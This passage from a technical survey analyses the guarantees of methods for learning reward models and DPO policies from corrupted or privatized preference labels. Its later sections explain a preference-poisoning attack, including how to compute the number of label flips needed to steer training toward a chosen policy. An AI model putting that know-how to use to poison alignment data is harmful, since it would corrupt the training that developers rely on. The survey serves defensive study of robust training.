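The same ratio, ε/m, determined how far an adversary could move a single topic. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound of order ε for any estimator. So if the adversary only reverses labels and the data cover every feature direction, a robust method can improve the constants but not the dependence on ε.

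The case for robust methods is stronger when the adversary can also write the outputs, as Mandal and colleagues allow, because a single pair whose z is 100 times the usual length can influence the fit as much as 100 ordinary labels.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Mandal and colleagues build on an estimator that Awasthi and colleagues analyzed. It looks for the weights θ and the set of (1 − ε)n labels that together give the highest likelihood, and it alternates between the two:

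1. Start with θ = 0.
2. Compute the probability of each label under the current θ and keep the (1 − ε)n most probable labels.
3. Refit θ to the kept labels by logistic regression, with a limit on the length of θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood improves by less than ε².

In the earlier comparison, 90 of 100 clean labels prefer A to B. If an adversary reverses five of those 90, there are 85 votes for A and 15 for B. At θ = 0 every label has probability one half, so the first choice of which five labels to drop is arbitrary. The refitted model favors A whichever five are dropped, which makes votes for B less probable than votes for A. The next round therefore drops five votes for B, and fitting the remaining 85 and 10 gives a gap of 2.14. The round after that again drops five votes for B, so the fit stays the same and the procedure stops.

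| What the adversary did | Votes for A and B | Ordinary fit | Trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed five votes for A | 85 and 15 | 1.73 | 2.14 |
| Nothing | 90 and 10 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Reversed five votes for B | 95 and 5 | 2.94 | No finite value |

The true gap is 2.20. Trimming almost corrects the effect of an attack on the majority, but it increases the error from the opposite attack. It also exaggerates the gap when there is no attack, because the least probable labels include honest minority votes. The theory rules out the extreme case by assuming that ε is small and limiting the length of θ.

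### Why the procedure may not find the best fit

Each step of the procedure is easy. When the kept set is fixed, logistic regression is a convex problem, and when θ is fixed, sorting the labels finds the best set to keep. The joint problem is not convex, so alternating between the two steps can stop at a suboptimal solution.

For example, suppose the labels are nearly tied, with 52 favoring A and 48 favoring B, and ε is again 0.05. If the arbitrary first choice drops five labels for A, the remaining 47 for A and 48 for B give a gap of −0.02. Labels for A are now slightly less probable, so the next round drops five of them again, and the procedure stops with B ahead. Dropping five labels for B instead would have given a higher likelihood and a gap of 0.19.

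Mandal and colleagues therefore prove only that the procedure reaches an approximate stationary point, which takes at most on the order of L/ε² rounds. At such a point, moving θ toward the true weights raises the average log-likelihood of the kept labels at a rate of at most order Lε. They then show that every approximate stationary point lies close to the true weights, so stopping at a bad one does limited harm. In the near-tie, both stopping points are within about 0.11 of the ordinary estimate of 0.08, although one of them reverses the ranking.

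For logistic regression with corrupted labels and clean features, Awasthi and colleagues bound the error in the weights by a constant times ε·log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.046 times that constant. They also analyse models with unbounded labels, where trimming matters more. For linear regression with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, an earlier analysis of trimming gave an error of order σ however few labels were corrupt, while theirs gives σε·log(1/ε).

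### Corrupted features

Trimming alone does not protect against corrupted features. A pair with a very long z can shift the weights so far that the model gives the pair's label a high probability, and the next round of trimming then keeps the pair.

Discarding pairs with unusually long feature differences would not be enough. Suppose a reward model has 100 features and the honest pairs have feature differences z of length 1, spread evenly over all directions. The honest variance in any one direction is then 1/100. If an adversary writes 1% of the pairs so that every z has length 1 but points the same way, no single pair looks unusual, but together they contribute a variance of 0.01 in that direction, about as much as all the honest pairs combined.

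To catch such pairs, Mandal and colleagues first whiten the features, rescaling them so that clean data have about the same variance in every direction. The corrupted direction then has about twice the variance of the others. A filtering algorithm removes points that distort the mean or variance in this way, and trimming runs on the rest.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean features. Awasthi and colleagues assume it is known. Mandal and colleagues estimate it from a third of the data with a method that is robust to corruption, then use another third for the reward and the last third for the policy. The covariance step is slow because the exponent in its running time grows as ε shrinks.

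### From a reward estimate to a policy

Mandal and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap of the final policy. Their guarantees apply to tasks with H steps in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in K known features. A chatbot that gives a single answer corresponds to H = 1.

If the comparisons vary enough in every feature direction, a condition called uniform coverage, the trimmed estimate is close to the true weights. The algorithm can then pass it straight to an existing method for reinforcement learning on corrupted data. With weaker coverage, the estimate may be far off in directions that the comparisons rarely test. The algorithm then builds a confidence set, which contains every θ within a length limit whose average log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the trimmed estimate's:

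ζ = 6εH√K + a term of order (K/n)·log n

With high probability the true weights are in this set. The second term vanishes as labels accumulate, but the first is an error floor.

The learner then chooses a pessimistic policy, one that does well under the least favorable rewards in the set. Suppose that, across the rewards in the set, a familiar style of answer is worth 0.8 to 1.2 more than the reference policy's answers, and an unusual style is worth −1 to 3 more. Both ranges have a midpoint of 1, but the pessimistic choice is the familiar style because it gains at least 0.8. The learner needs a reference policy for comparison because preference labels determine only differences in reward.

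The margin can be wide. With one step, 100 features and ε = 0.01, its first term is 0.6 per label. A reward that rates all answers equally has a loss of 0.69 per label, so it stays in the set unless the trimmed estimate's loss is below 0.09. While it is in the set, no policy has a positive worst-case advantage over the reference.

### Three coverage assumptions and three rates

Mandal and colleagues prove a different rate under each of three coverage assumptions. The values below include only the powers of ε.

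| Coverage assumption | Rate | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage: the data vary in every feature direction | Nearly ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Bounded relative condition number: in every direction, the target policy varies at most a fixed multiple α as much as the data | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio: the target policy's average features lie in directions that the data cover well | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

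With one feature for each type of comparison, α is the largest ratio between a type's share under the target policy and its share in the data. If medical questions make up 10% of comparisons under the target policy and 2% of the data, α is at least 5. The data need not include types that never occur under the target policy, so this requirement is much weaker than uniform coverage.

The ε^(1/4) rate comes more from the algorithm than from the data. To find the least favorable rewards, the algorithm needs the slope of the best achievable value with respect to θ. The existing reinforcement-learning method returns only the value, with an error f of order √ε. Estimating the slope from the values at two points a distance h apart gives an error of roughly f/h from the values and h from the step size. The best step is h = √f, which leaves an error of order √f, or ε^(1/4).

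To get the √ε rate, Mandal and colleagues design a method that also returns the average features of the policy it finds. In a linear model these average features are the slope, so no division by h is needed and the error stays at order √ε. The number of calls to the method also falls from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε. This result requires the generalized coverage ratio and the relative condition number to be bounded together, which is a stronger requirement than the table suggests.

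The near-linear rate is weaker than it looks at realistic values of ε. In full, the bound is of order

[(H³ + √(HK)) / ξ] · ε · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε)))

where ξ measures how well the data cover the worst direction, L here limits the length of a trajectory's features, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the square-root part of the exponential multiplies the bound by about 14 and turns 0.01 into 0.14, which is worse than √ε. It falls below √ε only when ε is under about 0.0036. With L = 1, the remaining part adds another factor of 7.4.

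The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5ε. Features of limited length cannot vary strongly in many directions at once, so with one step, features of length at most 1 and K = 100, this condition can hold only if ε is at most 0.008. The √ε bound is similarly limited because it also contains the factor H²K^(3/2). With one step, K = 100 and every other constant set to 1, the bound at ε = 0.01 is 100, but no policy in this model can be more than 20 worse than another, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.0004. These results are better evidence of how the error scales with corruption than of how much corruption a particular system can tolerate.

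The same pattern appears with several agents. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, apply the trimmed estimator separately to each agent's preferences. They obtain a near-linear rate under uniform coverage, and √ε when the data cover only a Nash equilibrium (in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone) and the policies reached when one agent deviates from it. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents.

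All of these results assume that the features are fixed and known. Nika and colleagues write that they know of no corruption-robust maximum likelihood method beyond generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. A language-model reward model learns its features from the labels, so the theorems could apply at most to its final linear layer, and only if the earlier layers were trained on clean data and then frozen.

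### A separate offset for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every label but let the model explain some of them away. Their method, R³M, gives label i its own offset δᵢ and sets the probability of the observed choice to σ(dᵢ + δᵢ). A large positive offset makes a surprising label probable without any change to the reward model. To stop the offsets from explaining everything, the method charges a penalty of λ|δᵢ|, known as an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to set most offsets to exactly zero. The loss for one label is

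−log σ(d + δ) + λ|δ|

For a fixed reward model, the best offset has a closed form. When δ is positive, increasing it slightly lowers the first term at the rate 1 − σ(d + δ) and raises the penalty at the rate λ. The two balance when σ(d + δ) = 1 − λ, which gives

δ = max{ log(1/λ − 1) − d, 0 }

The algorithm alternates between this formula and an ordinary gradient step on the reward model, so it costs little more than standard training.

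The formula also shows what the offset does to the fit. If a label is unsurprising, with 1 − σ(d) at or below λ, its offset is zero and its push is unchanged. If it is more surprising, the offset grows until 1 − σ(d + δ) equals λ. Every label therefore has a push of

min{ 1 − σ(d), λ }

times z. With λ = 0.5, a reversed label on a pair that the model orders correctly by a gap of 3 pushes with strength 0.5 instead of 0.95, and a correct label on the same pair keeps its 0.05. The cap does nothing about the length of z, so it offers no protection against corrupted features.

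Like trimming, the cap weakens honest minority votes. With λ = 0.5, clean votes of 90 and 10 give a gap of 2.83 instead of 2.20. Lower values of λ severely distort close comparisons. With λ = 0.3, votes on both sides reach the cap when the gap is small, so the majority keeps widening the gap until it exceeds log(1/0.3 − 1), about 0.85. Votes of 55 and 45 then give a gap of 1.12 instead of 0.20, which keeps the ranking right but makes the model far too confident in it.

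The distortion is smaller when clean labels are nearly certain, because honest minority votes are then rare. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters (Long Version)* (2013) tested an earlier version of the idea, per-label offsets for annotation errors, under this favourable condition, using simulated data with 10 highly informative features. The offsets consistently improved on standard logistic regression when some labels were wrong. With no errors present, the fit was no worse than the standard one and almost all the offsets were zero.

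### What the consistency theorem shows

The main theorem for R³M covers a finite table of M reward values, one for each prompt and answer, with limits on the size of the rewards and the true offsets. If s of the n labels have a nonzero true offset, then with high probability the average squared error in the reward gaps of the training pairs is at most

(4/γ²) · (4s/n + C₀M/n)

where C₀ is a constant and γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function within these limits. The second term is the usual sampling error. The first goes to zero only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset.

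| Comparisons n | 4s/n with s = √n outliers | 4s/n with 1% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Bukharin and colleagues point out that corruption does not change the order of the error as long as s is at most M. With 1,000 prompts and two answers to each, M is 2,000, so a constant 1% of bad labels stays within that limit up to 200,000 comparisons. Beyond that, the outliers dominate and the bound stops improving. Labeling errors usually come from a steady process, such as a fixed share of careless workers, so a constant fraction is the more realistic assumption for a growing dataset.

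No estimator could remove this floor, because an adversary can use the whole 1% to reverse the ranking on one rare topic. The average squared error then stays at least of order 0.01, and a bound on that average can hold even when the model is completely wrong about the topic.

The theorem supports the offsets less than it may appear to. It sets λ = 1/n in a loss that averages the likelihood over n labels but sums the penalties, so the effective penalty is 1 per label. The closed form then gives every label an offset of zero, because the push 1 − σ(d) never exceeds 1. The estimator is therefore ordinary logistic regression with a limit on the rewards, and the theorem shows that this fit tolerates sparse outliers, in line with the calculation at the start of this section. It does not show that R³M can identify outliers, although Bukharin and colleagues present it as a proof that the method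 can both learn the reward and do this. The bound also covers the average squared error in the offsets, but when few true offsets differ from zero, that average is small even if the method detects none of them. The argument for smaller values of λ, which do change the fit, rests on experiments.

### Bias that the model can represent

Neither estimator corrects a systematic bias toward a feature that the reward model can represent. In the earlier padding example, trimming ten labels raises the padded answer's false advantage from 0.5 to 0.8. Offsets with λ = 0.5 have almost the same effect, because only the correct votes for the concise answer receive positive offsets. Both methods treat disagreement with the fitted model as a sign of error, but here the fitted model is biased.

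The theorems are consistent with this failure because they assume little corruption. An adversary would have to reverse about 24 of every 100 labels to match the effect of the taste for padding, far more than the near-linear bound allows. R³M assumes that outliers are sparse, but this bias gives a nonzero offset to every comparison between answers of different length. The guarantees do apply if the bias affects only a small share of comparisons, for example because labelers reward padding only when tired, but even then the error does not vanish unless that share does.

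### What the learner has to know

Trimming requires a value for ε, which determines how many labels to drop, when to stop and how wide to make the confidence set. If the value is too low, corrupted labels remain and the set may exclude the true weights. If it is too high, the method discards uncorrupted labels and the learner becomes more pessimistic than necessary.

R³M replaces ε with λ, which a developer also has to choose. Cross-validation on labels from the same corrupted source is not a reliable way to choose it. In the example with 85 and 15 votes, new labels from that source are most probable under a gap of 1.73, so the ordinary fit scores better on held-out labels than the more accurate 2.14. In their robot simulations, Bukharin and colleagues select settings by the trained policy's return, which a developer who has only the labels cannot measure. A small set of trusted comparisons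 could be used to choose λ instead.

### When the worst outcomes matter most

Some applications aim to improve the worst outcomes rather than the average, which can hide rare disasters. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends robust reward learning to this goal. Its objective is conditional value-at-risk, the average reward over the worst fraction q (α in the paper) of trajectories. In each of T episodes, the learner runs a policy and receives one label that compares the resulting trajectory with a fixed reference. An adversary can reverse up to C labels after seeing them, and the learner knows C or an upper bound on it.

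The method adapts a weighting scheme from the dueling-bandit work of Di and colleagues. Before each label arrives, it measures how far z points in a direction that earlier comparisons have tested poorly. The higher this uncertainty, the less weight the label may get. Each reversal can then shift the estimate by at most a fixed amount χ, in units of the current uncertainty, and the learner widens its confidence set by χC to allow for all the reversals. Unlike trimming and offsets, the method does not single out minority votes, because the weight does not depend on the label.

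Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. When the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most of order

(K/γ)·√(T/q) + K·C/(γq)

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Focusing on the worst 5% of trajectories (q = 0.05) instead of the average multiplies the clean term by 4.5 and the corruption term by 20. An adversary can cause more harm by making the learner misjudge the trajectories in this small group, much as it could by concentrating its changes on a rare topic. If C is a constant fraction ε of the labels, the corruption term adds a fixed amount proportional to ε/q to the regret of every episode. At ε = 0.01 and q = 0.05 that ratio is 0.2. Since this is an upper bound, the true cost could be lower.

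Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulated task with two steps, nine options and two reward features, with q = 0.2. Over 6,000 episodes with 20 reversals and known transition probabilities, its average regret under four kinds of attack was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for the same method with equal weights. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than the weighted method, because it used a smaller confidence set. But with 80 reversals, or 1.3% of the labels, that smaller set failed to contain the true weights throughout the run in all ten trials.

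## Guarantees for direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model that a developer could repair before training the policy, so a wrong label changes the policy directly. Some methods with proven guarantees limit the loss from any one label, while others weight the comparisons differently.

### A loss with a ceiling

Zhou and colleagues use a squared loss, which forecasters call the Brier score. For one label it is (1 − σ(d))², where d is the implied reward gap between the marked winner and the marked loser. This loss never exceeds 1, whereas the logistic loss has no upper limit.

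The table compares the two losses on a reversed label when the model orders the pair correctly by the gap shown. The push is the rate at which the loss changes with d, so it measures how strongly the label influences the fit.

| Model's gap | Logistic loss | Logistic push | Squared loss | Squared push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
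| 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

The push from the squared loss peaks at 0.30, when the model gives the label a probability of one third, and falls toward zero as that probability drops further. A label that contradicts a confident model therefore has almost no effect. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also means that a correct label does little to fix a confident mistake. If the model misorders a pair by a gap of 10, the correct label has a push of only 0.0001.

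For any pair, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to d is the gradient of the logistic loss times 2σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). This factor doesn't depend on which response the label prefers, so the two losses give the same fit to a single comparison with many labels. The fits differ when comparisons share features, because the squared loss gives less weight to pairs with σ(d) near 0 or 1 than to pairs with σ(d) near 1/2.

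### SquareχPO and its guarantee

SquareχPO applies this loss to χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that penalizes large departures from the reference policy more heavily. DPO computes implied rewards from log u, where u is the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), while χPO computes them from u + log u. Suppose β is 0.1 and the labels imply that a very rare answer's reward is 1.39 higher than that of typical answers, whose probabilities hardly change. DPO then multiplies the rare answer's probability by about a million. χPO multiplies it by only about 12, which is enough to raise u + log u from 1 to the required 14.9. An inflated reward for a rarely seen answer therefore does much less harm under χPO.

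SquareχPO also clips the implied reward gap to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. True gaps never exceed R, so clipping cannot rule out the correct fit. Zhou and colleagues take this step from χPO and say that it mainly makes the bound slightly tighter. The protection against wrong labels comes from the squared loss.

The guarantee covers Huber's label model with contamination fraction ε. It assumes that both outputs in each pair come from the reference policy, that the policy class Π contains the best policy under the regularized objective, and that no policy in the class implies a reward gap above V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap against a comparison policy π\* is then at most of order

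e^(2R) · (V/R) · √ω · [ √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √ε ]

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class. For log-linear policies, log |Π| is replaced by roughly the number of features. The coverage coefficient ω is the average of π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the answers that π\* gives. If π\* always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 10% of the time, ω is 10.

This result improves on the robust DPO bound of Chowdhury and colleagues in two respects. Only the comparison policy needs good coverage, not every policy in the class, and the sampling term vanishes as n grows even for policies that are not log-linear. It can therefore apply to neural networks if training finds the minimum of the loss. Training may not find it, because the squared loss is not convex in the gap and, as the table shows, is nearly flat where the model is confidently wrong.

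Zhou and colleagues also extend the method to preferences that form cycles, where the goal is a policy with the highest possible win rate against its strongest opponent. The error floor again has order √ε, but the guarantee now requires the data to cover more than a single policy.

### A tighter analysis of the same method

Weng, He and Zhou (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that the error floor of unmodified SquareχPO is of order ε instead of √ε. Running the method does not require knowing ε.

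A simplified version of the problem shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose labels are unlimited. Let p be the true probability for a comparison, p + s the corrupted one, and p̂ the fitted one. Under Huber's label model, s is at most ε in size for every comparison. Since p̂ minimizes the average squared distance to p + s, and p was also available as a fit, rearranging gives

average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2 · average of s(p̂ − p)

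Since |p̂ − p| is at most 1, the right side is at most 2ε, so the root mean square error e is at most √(2ε). A tighter bound follows because the average of |p̂ − p| is at most e. The inequality then becomes e² ≤ 2εe, so e is at most 2ε. At ε = 0.01, this lowers the bound from 0.14 to 0.02.

This argument fails against a strong adversary, who can make s large on chosen comparisons. As with R³M, if the adversary reverses every label on one rare topic, the average squared error stays of order ε, so the typical error is of order √ε.

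The tighter rate matters a great deal in practice because the factor multiplying it is large. The table shows the contamination fraction above which the bound exceeds R, the largest possible loss of reward. The calculation uses V = R and ω = 10, sets every unstated constant to 1, and ignores sampling error.

| Largest reward R | Limit with √ε | Limit with ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.0006% | 0.24% |

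Lower bounds for simpler problems match the dependence on ε, as Weng and colleagues point out, but not the factor in front, so SquareχPO may do better than the table suggests.

Whether the ordinary log loss has a comparable guarantee under Huber corruption remains open. Weng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the loss being unbounded. With unlimited labels, the log loss would do nearly as well. Its fit minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the corrupted probabilities. The divergence of the true model from them is at most ε²/[p(1 − p)], and any divergence is at least twice the squared distance. If no true gap exceeds 1, these bounds limit the typical error to about 2.6ε. The remaining difficulty therefore seems to lie in finite datasets, where a few labels with very high losses can dominate the total. This problem is less serious for linear models with bounded weights, because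 the shift in an ordinary logistic fit is then at most εL/(γm), as shown earlier.

### When a privacy step randomizes the labels

Randomized response, the privacy technique introduced earlier, flips labels at a known rate η = 1/(1 + e^k), where a smaller k means more privacy. Undoing the flips multiplies the remaining signal, along with any error in it, by

c = 1/(1 − 2η) = (e^k + 1)/(e^k − 1)

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study what happens when an adversary also corrupts a fraction ε of the labels, either before or after the randomization. They use one estimator for both cases. It replaces each received label ℓ̃, which is 0 or 1, with

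c · (ℓ̃ − η)

in the logistic loss. The average of this number over the random flips is the label that went into the randomizer.

If the adversary reverses a label from 1 to 0 before randomization, the average corrected label also changes by 1. Reversing the received label after randomization changes the corrected label by c, because the correction scales up the received label to offset the weakening caused by randomization, and this amplifies the tampering too.

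Suppose 80% of clean labels favor answer A, k is 1, and an adversary changes 5% of all labels from A to B. If the adversary acts before randomization, the corrected share favoring A falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and the fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 1.10. If it acts after randomization, the share falls to 0.69 and the gap to 0.81, and the difference between the two cases grows as privacy gets stronger.

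| Privacy parameter k | Flip rate η | c | Shift from corruption before | Shift from corruption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A labeler who enters a false label into a working randomizer corrupts the data before randomization. Someone who tampers with the stored labels corrupts the data after randomization, as does a labeler who bypasses the randomizer and submits a chosen label directly. Privacy software that runs on the labeler's own device can be bypassed in this way.

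Zhou, Wu and Orabona prove their rates for linear rewards and log-linear policies, against an adversary who inspects the labels before choosing which to change. If the data cover every feature direction, the error in the weights is at most of order

- [ε + c·√(log(1/δ)/n)] / (γξ) when corruption comes before randomization
- [c·ε + c·√(log(1/δ)/n)] / (γξ) when it comes after

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function and ξ measures coverage of the worst direction. The sampling term is the same in both cases. With weaker coverage, ε becomes √ε. The next table puts the corruption terms beside those for SquareχPO, leaving out all other factors.

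| Setting | Corruption before | Corruption after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, strong adversary, full coverage | ε | c·ε |
| Linear model, strong adversary, weaker coverage | √ε | c·√ε |
| SquareχPO, Huber's label model, original analysis | √ε | √(c·ε) |
| SquareχPO, Huber's label model, tighter analysis | ε | c·ε |

All of these are upper bounds. Known lower bounds for simpler problems support the extra factor c in the last row, and Zhou, Wu and Orabona expect it to be necessary in the first row too. They suspect that √c might be enough in the second row. They report that experiments with GPT2-large, a small language model, reproduced the difference between the two orders.

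Their estimator is equivalent to the robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, so the analysis also improves the known guarantees for that method. With random flips alone, its error falls as 1/√n, even where the earlier proof gave only n^(−1/4). Against a strong adversary, some error remains however large n is. The DPO bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, because ordinary DPO has no equivalent of the pessimistic policy choice that a separate reward model allows.

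In the same paper, Zhou, Wu and Orabona point out an error in the proof of Mandal and colleagues' reward-model bound under uniform coverage, and say that the correct bound has an extra factor of 1/γ. For reward gaps of up to 3, that factor is about 22, which further narrows the range of ε in which the bound is informative.

For privacy without corruption, Weng and colleagues prove that the loss described earlier, which includes the flips in the probability model, achieves a near-optimal rate, so no special loss is needed. Earlier work had proved only a slower rate for this loss and had designed corrected losses to improve on it. In a small test with GPT2-large, 1,697 synthetic comparisons of financial advice and k = 0.5, the policies trained with this loss, the corrected log loss and the squared loss each beat the starting model in roughly 64% to 66% of comparisons. The differences were within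 the variation between runs.

### Why a flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show that for log-linear policies, an attacker with a particular policy in mind can work out which labels to reverse without retraining the policy for every candidate set of flips. Their result is equally useful to defenders.

Let z again be the features of the marked winner minus those of the marked loser. The constant in a log-linear policy's log-probabilities depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, and the implied reward gap is

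d = β(θ·z − b)

where b is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference policy and does not depend on θ. The gradient of the DPO loss, −log σ(d), with respect to θ is

−β(1 − σ(d))·z

Reversing the label changes the loss to −log σ(−d), whose gradient is +βσ(d)·z. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

βσ(d)·z + β(1 − σ(d))·z = βz

Flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by βz at every point in training, because the terms in σ(d) cancel. If the policy gives the original label a probability of 50%, the gradient goes from −0.5βz to +0.5βz. At 95%, it goes from −0.05βz to +0.95βz.

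This is the property of linear reward models used earlier, with an extra factor of β. For a neural-network policy, the change is still exact, but z becomes the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. That difference depends on the current parameters, so a value computed before training can't be relied on throughout.

### How many flips an attack needs

Let θ† be the weights of the policy that the attacker wants, and g† the gradient of the total clean loss at θ†. Training on the poisoned data ends at θ† only if the gradient there is zero, so the shifts from all the flipped labels must add up to −g†. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so z is at most 2 long and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The number of flips must therefore be at least

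‖g†‖ / (2β)

where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. If the attacker accepts a remaining gradient of length t at θ†, the minimum falls to (‖g†‖ − t)/(2β). The trained weights then lie within t/m of the target, where m is the smallest curvature of the loss. Poor coverage lowers m and so makes a near miss in the gradient a wider miss in the policy, which makes it harder for the attacker to be sure of hitting the target.

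Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons between a concise answer and a padded one, and 8,000 of the labels favor the concise answer. Let the only feature be 1 for concise answers and −1 for padded ones, so that every z has length 2, and let β be 0.1. The attacker wants a policy that is indifferent between the two answers, as the reference policy is. At that policy every label has probability one half, so each contributes 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 to the gradient. The 8,000 labels contribute 800 in one direction and the other 2,000 contribute 200 in the opposite direction, so ‖g†‖ is 600. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, which changes the gradient by 0.2, so the attacker needs at least 600/0.2 = 3,000 flips. That many is also enough, because it splits the labels 5,000 to 5,000.

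Yang and colleagues observe that lowering β weakens each flip, so canceling a fixed g† takes more flips. In this example, however, lowering β also shrinks ‖g†‖ in the same proportion, so the minimum number of flips stays the same. Lowering β alone therefore may not increase the number of flips an attack needs.

The formula guarantees a defender that no attacker with fewer than 3,000 flips can make training end at exactly this policy. The actual feature differences give a tighter bound, since k flips are not enough if the k largest values of β‖z‖ add up to less than ‖g†‖. Embeddings of two answers to the same question are often similar, so z is often small and the attacker could need many more than 3,000 flips.

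The certificate covers one target policy at a time, but an attacker can do harm without reaching any particular target. In the example, 1,000 flips lower the concise answer's share to 70% and its implied advantage from 1.39 to 0.85. The calculation also requires the gradient on clean labels, so if the dataset may already contain flips, it bounds only the number of further flips.

Meeting the minimum does not guarantee success, because the shifts must also point in the right direction. With many features, deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard in general. Adding new comparisons instead may also require many pairs, since an earlier analysis cited by Yang and colleagues found that the number of injected pairs must grow in proportion to the dataset.

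### Removing the pairs that could matter most

The length of βz is the same whichever answer the label favors. A defender can therefore compute how much damage a flip could do on every pair, and an attacker who only reverses labels cannot disguise it. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build two defenses on this. Both take a number K, an upper limit on how many labels the attacker has flipped. (K is not the number of features here.)

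Trim-K computes the score s = β‖z‖ for each of the n pairs, removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the pair with rank r among the top K a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

A small τ brings it close to Trim-K, and a large τ brings it close to ordinary DPO. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the highest-scoring pair has a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway down the top K has 0.30, and the lowest-scoring pair in the top K has almost 1.

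Unlike trimmed maximum likelihood, Trim-K removes pairs without using their labels, so it does not favor the majority. Its drawback is that the pairs it removes, those with the largest feature differences, are often the most informative.

Yang and colleagues compare the average gradient after the attack and the defense with the average gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data. They split the difference into two parts:

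- The defense's own bias is the change in the gradient that the defense would cause on clean labels. For Trim-K it is at most (K·s′ + S)/n, where S is the sum of the K highest scores and s′ is the highest score among the remaining pairs.
- The surviving attack is the effect of flipped labels that the defense did not remove. For Trim-K it is at most K·s′/(n − K).

Suppose K is 500 and there are 10,000 pairs, 500 with a score of 0.2 and the rest with 0.02. Without a defense, an attacker who flips the 500 high-scoring pairs can shift the average gradient by up to 500 × 0.2/10,000 = 0.010. After Trim-K, the flipped pairs that remain can shift it by at most 500 × 0.02/9,500, or about 0.001. But the bound on the bias from trimming is 0.011, which brings the total bound to 0.012, higher than the 0.010 without a defense.

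K flips can shift the gradient of undefended DPO by at most S/n, and the limit on Trim-K's bias includes S/n. The closed-form bound for Trim-K is therefore never better than the bound for undefended DPO. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank the methods. The case for Trim-K depends on its actual bias being much smaller than the limit, which happens when the removed pairs pull the policy in about the same direction as the remaining pairs.

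Yang and colleagues translate a gradient error Δ into a policy error by assuming that training stays within a fixed distance R of the reference weights. The weights then differ from those of clean DPO by at most Δ/μ at every training step, where μ is the smallest curvature of the trimmed loss, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most Δ²/(2μ²). Trimming can also lower μ, because it removes the longest feature differences. If the removed pairs were the only ones that differed along some feature direction, μ falls to zero and the guarantee no longer applies in that direction.

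Adding a quadratic penalty of strength λ on the distance from the reference weights raises the curvature to μ + λ but also adds up to λR to the bias. The bound on the weights becomes (Δ + λR)/(μ + λ), so the penalty helps when Δ is large relative to μ and hurts when the defense is already close to clean DPO.

### The test on Stanford Human Preferences

Yang and colleagues tested the defenses on 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 384-dimensional text embeddings as fixed features. They ran two attacks, each flipping 30% of the labels (48,000). One flips the highest-scoring pairs, and the other picks flips to steer training toward a chosen policy. They gave the defenses the correct K. On held-out prompts, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, using 100 candidate answers per prompt.

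| Attack | DPO without trimming | Soft-Trim-K | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pairs (no penalty) | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Targeted (all methods with the quadratic penalty) | 0.1296 | 0.1232 | 0.1176 |

The attack on high-scoring pairs is the most favorable case for Trim-K. If attacker and defender rank pairs by the same score and use the same K, Trim-K removes every flipped label, and the remaining 0.018 comes from losing 48,000 pairs. Adding the quadratic penalty made both defenses worse in this case.

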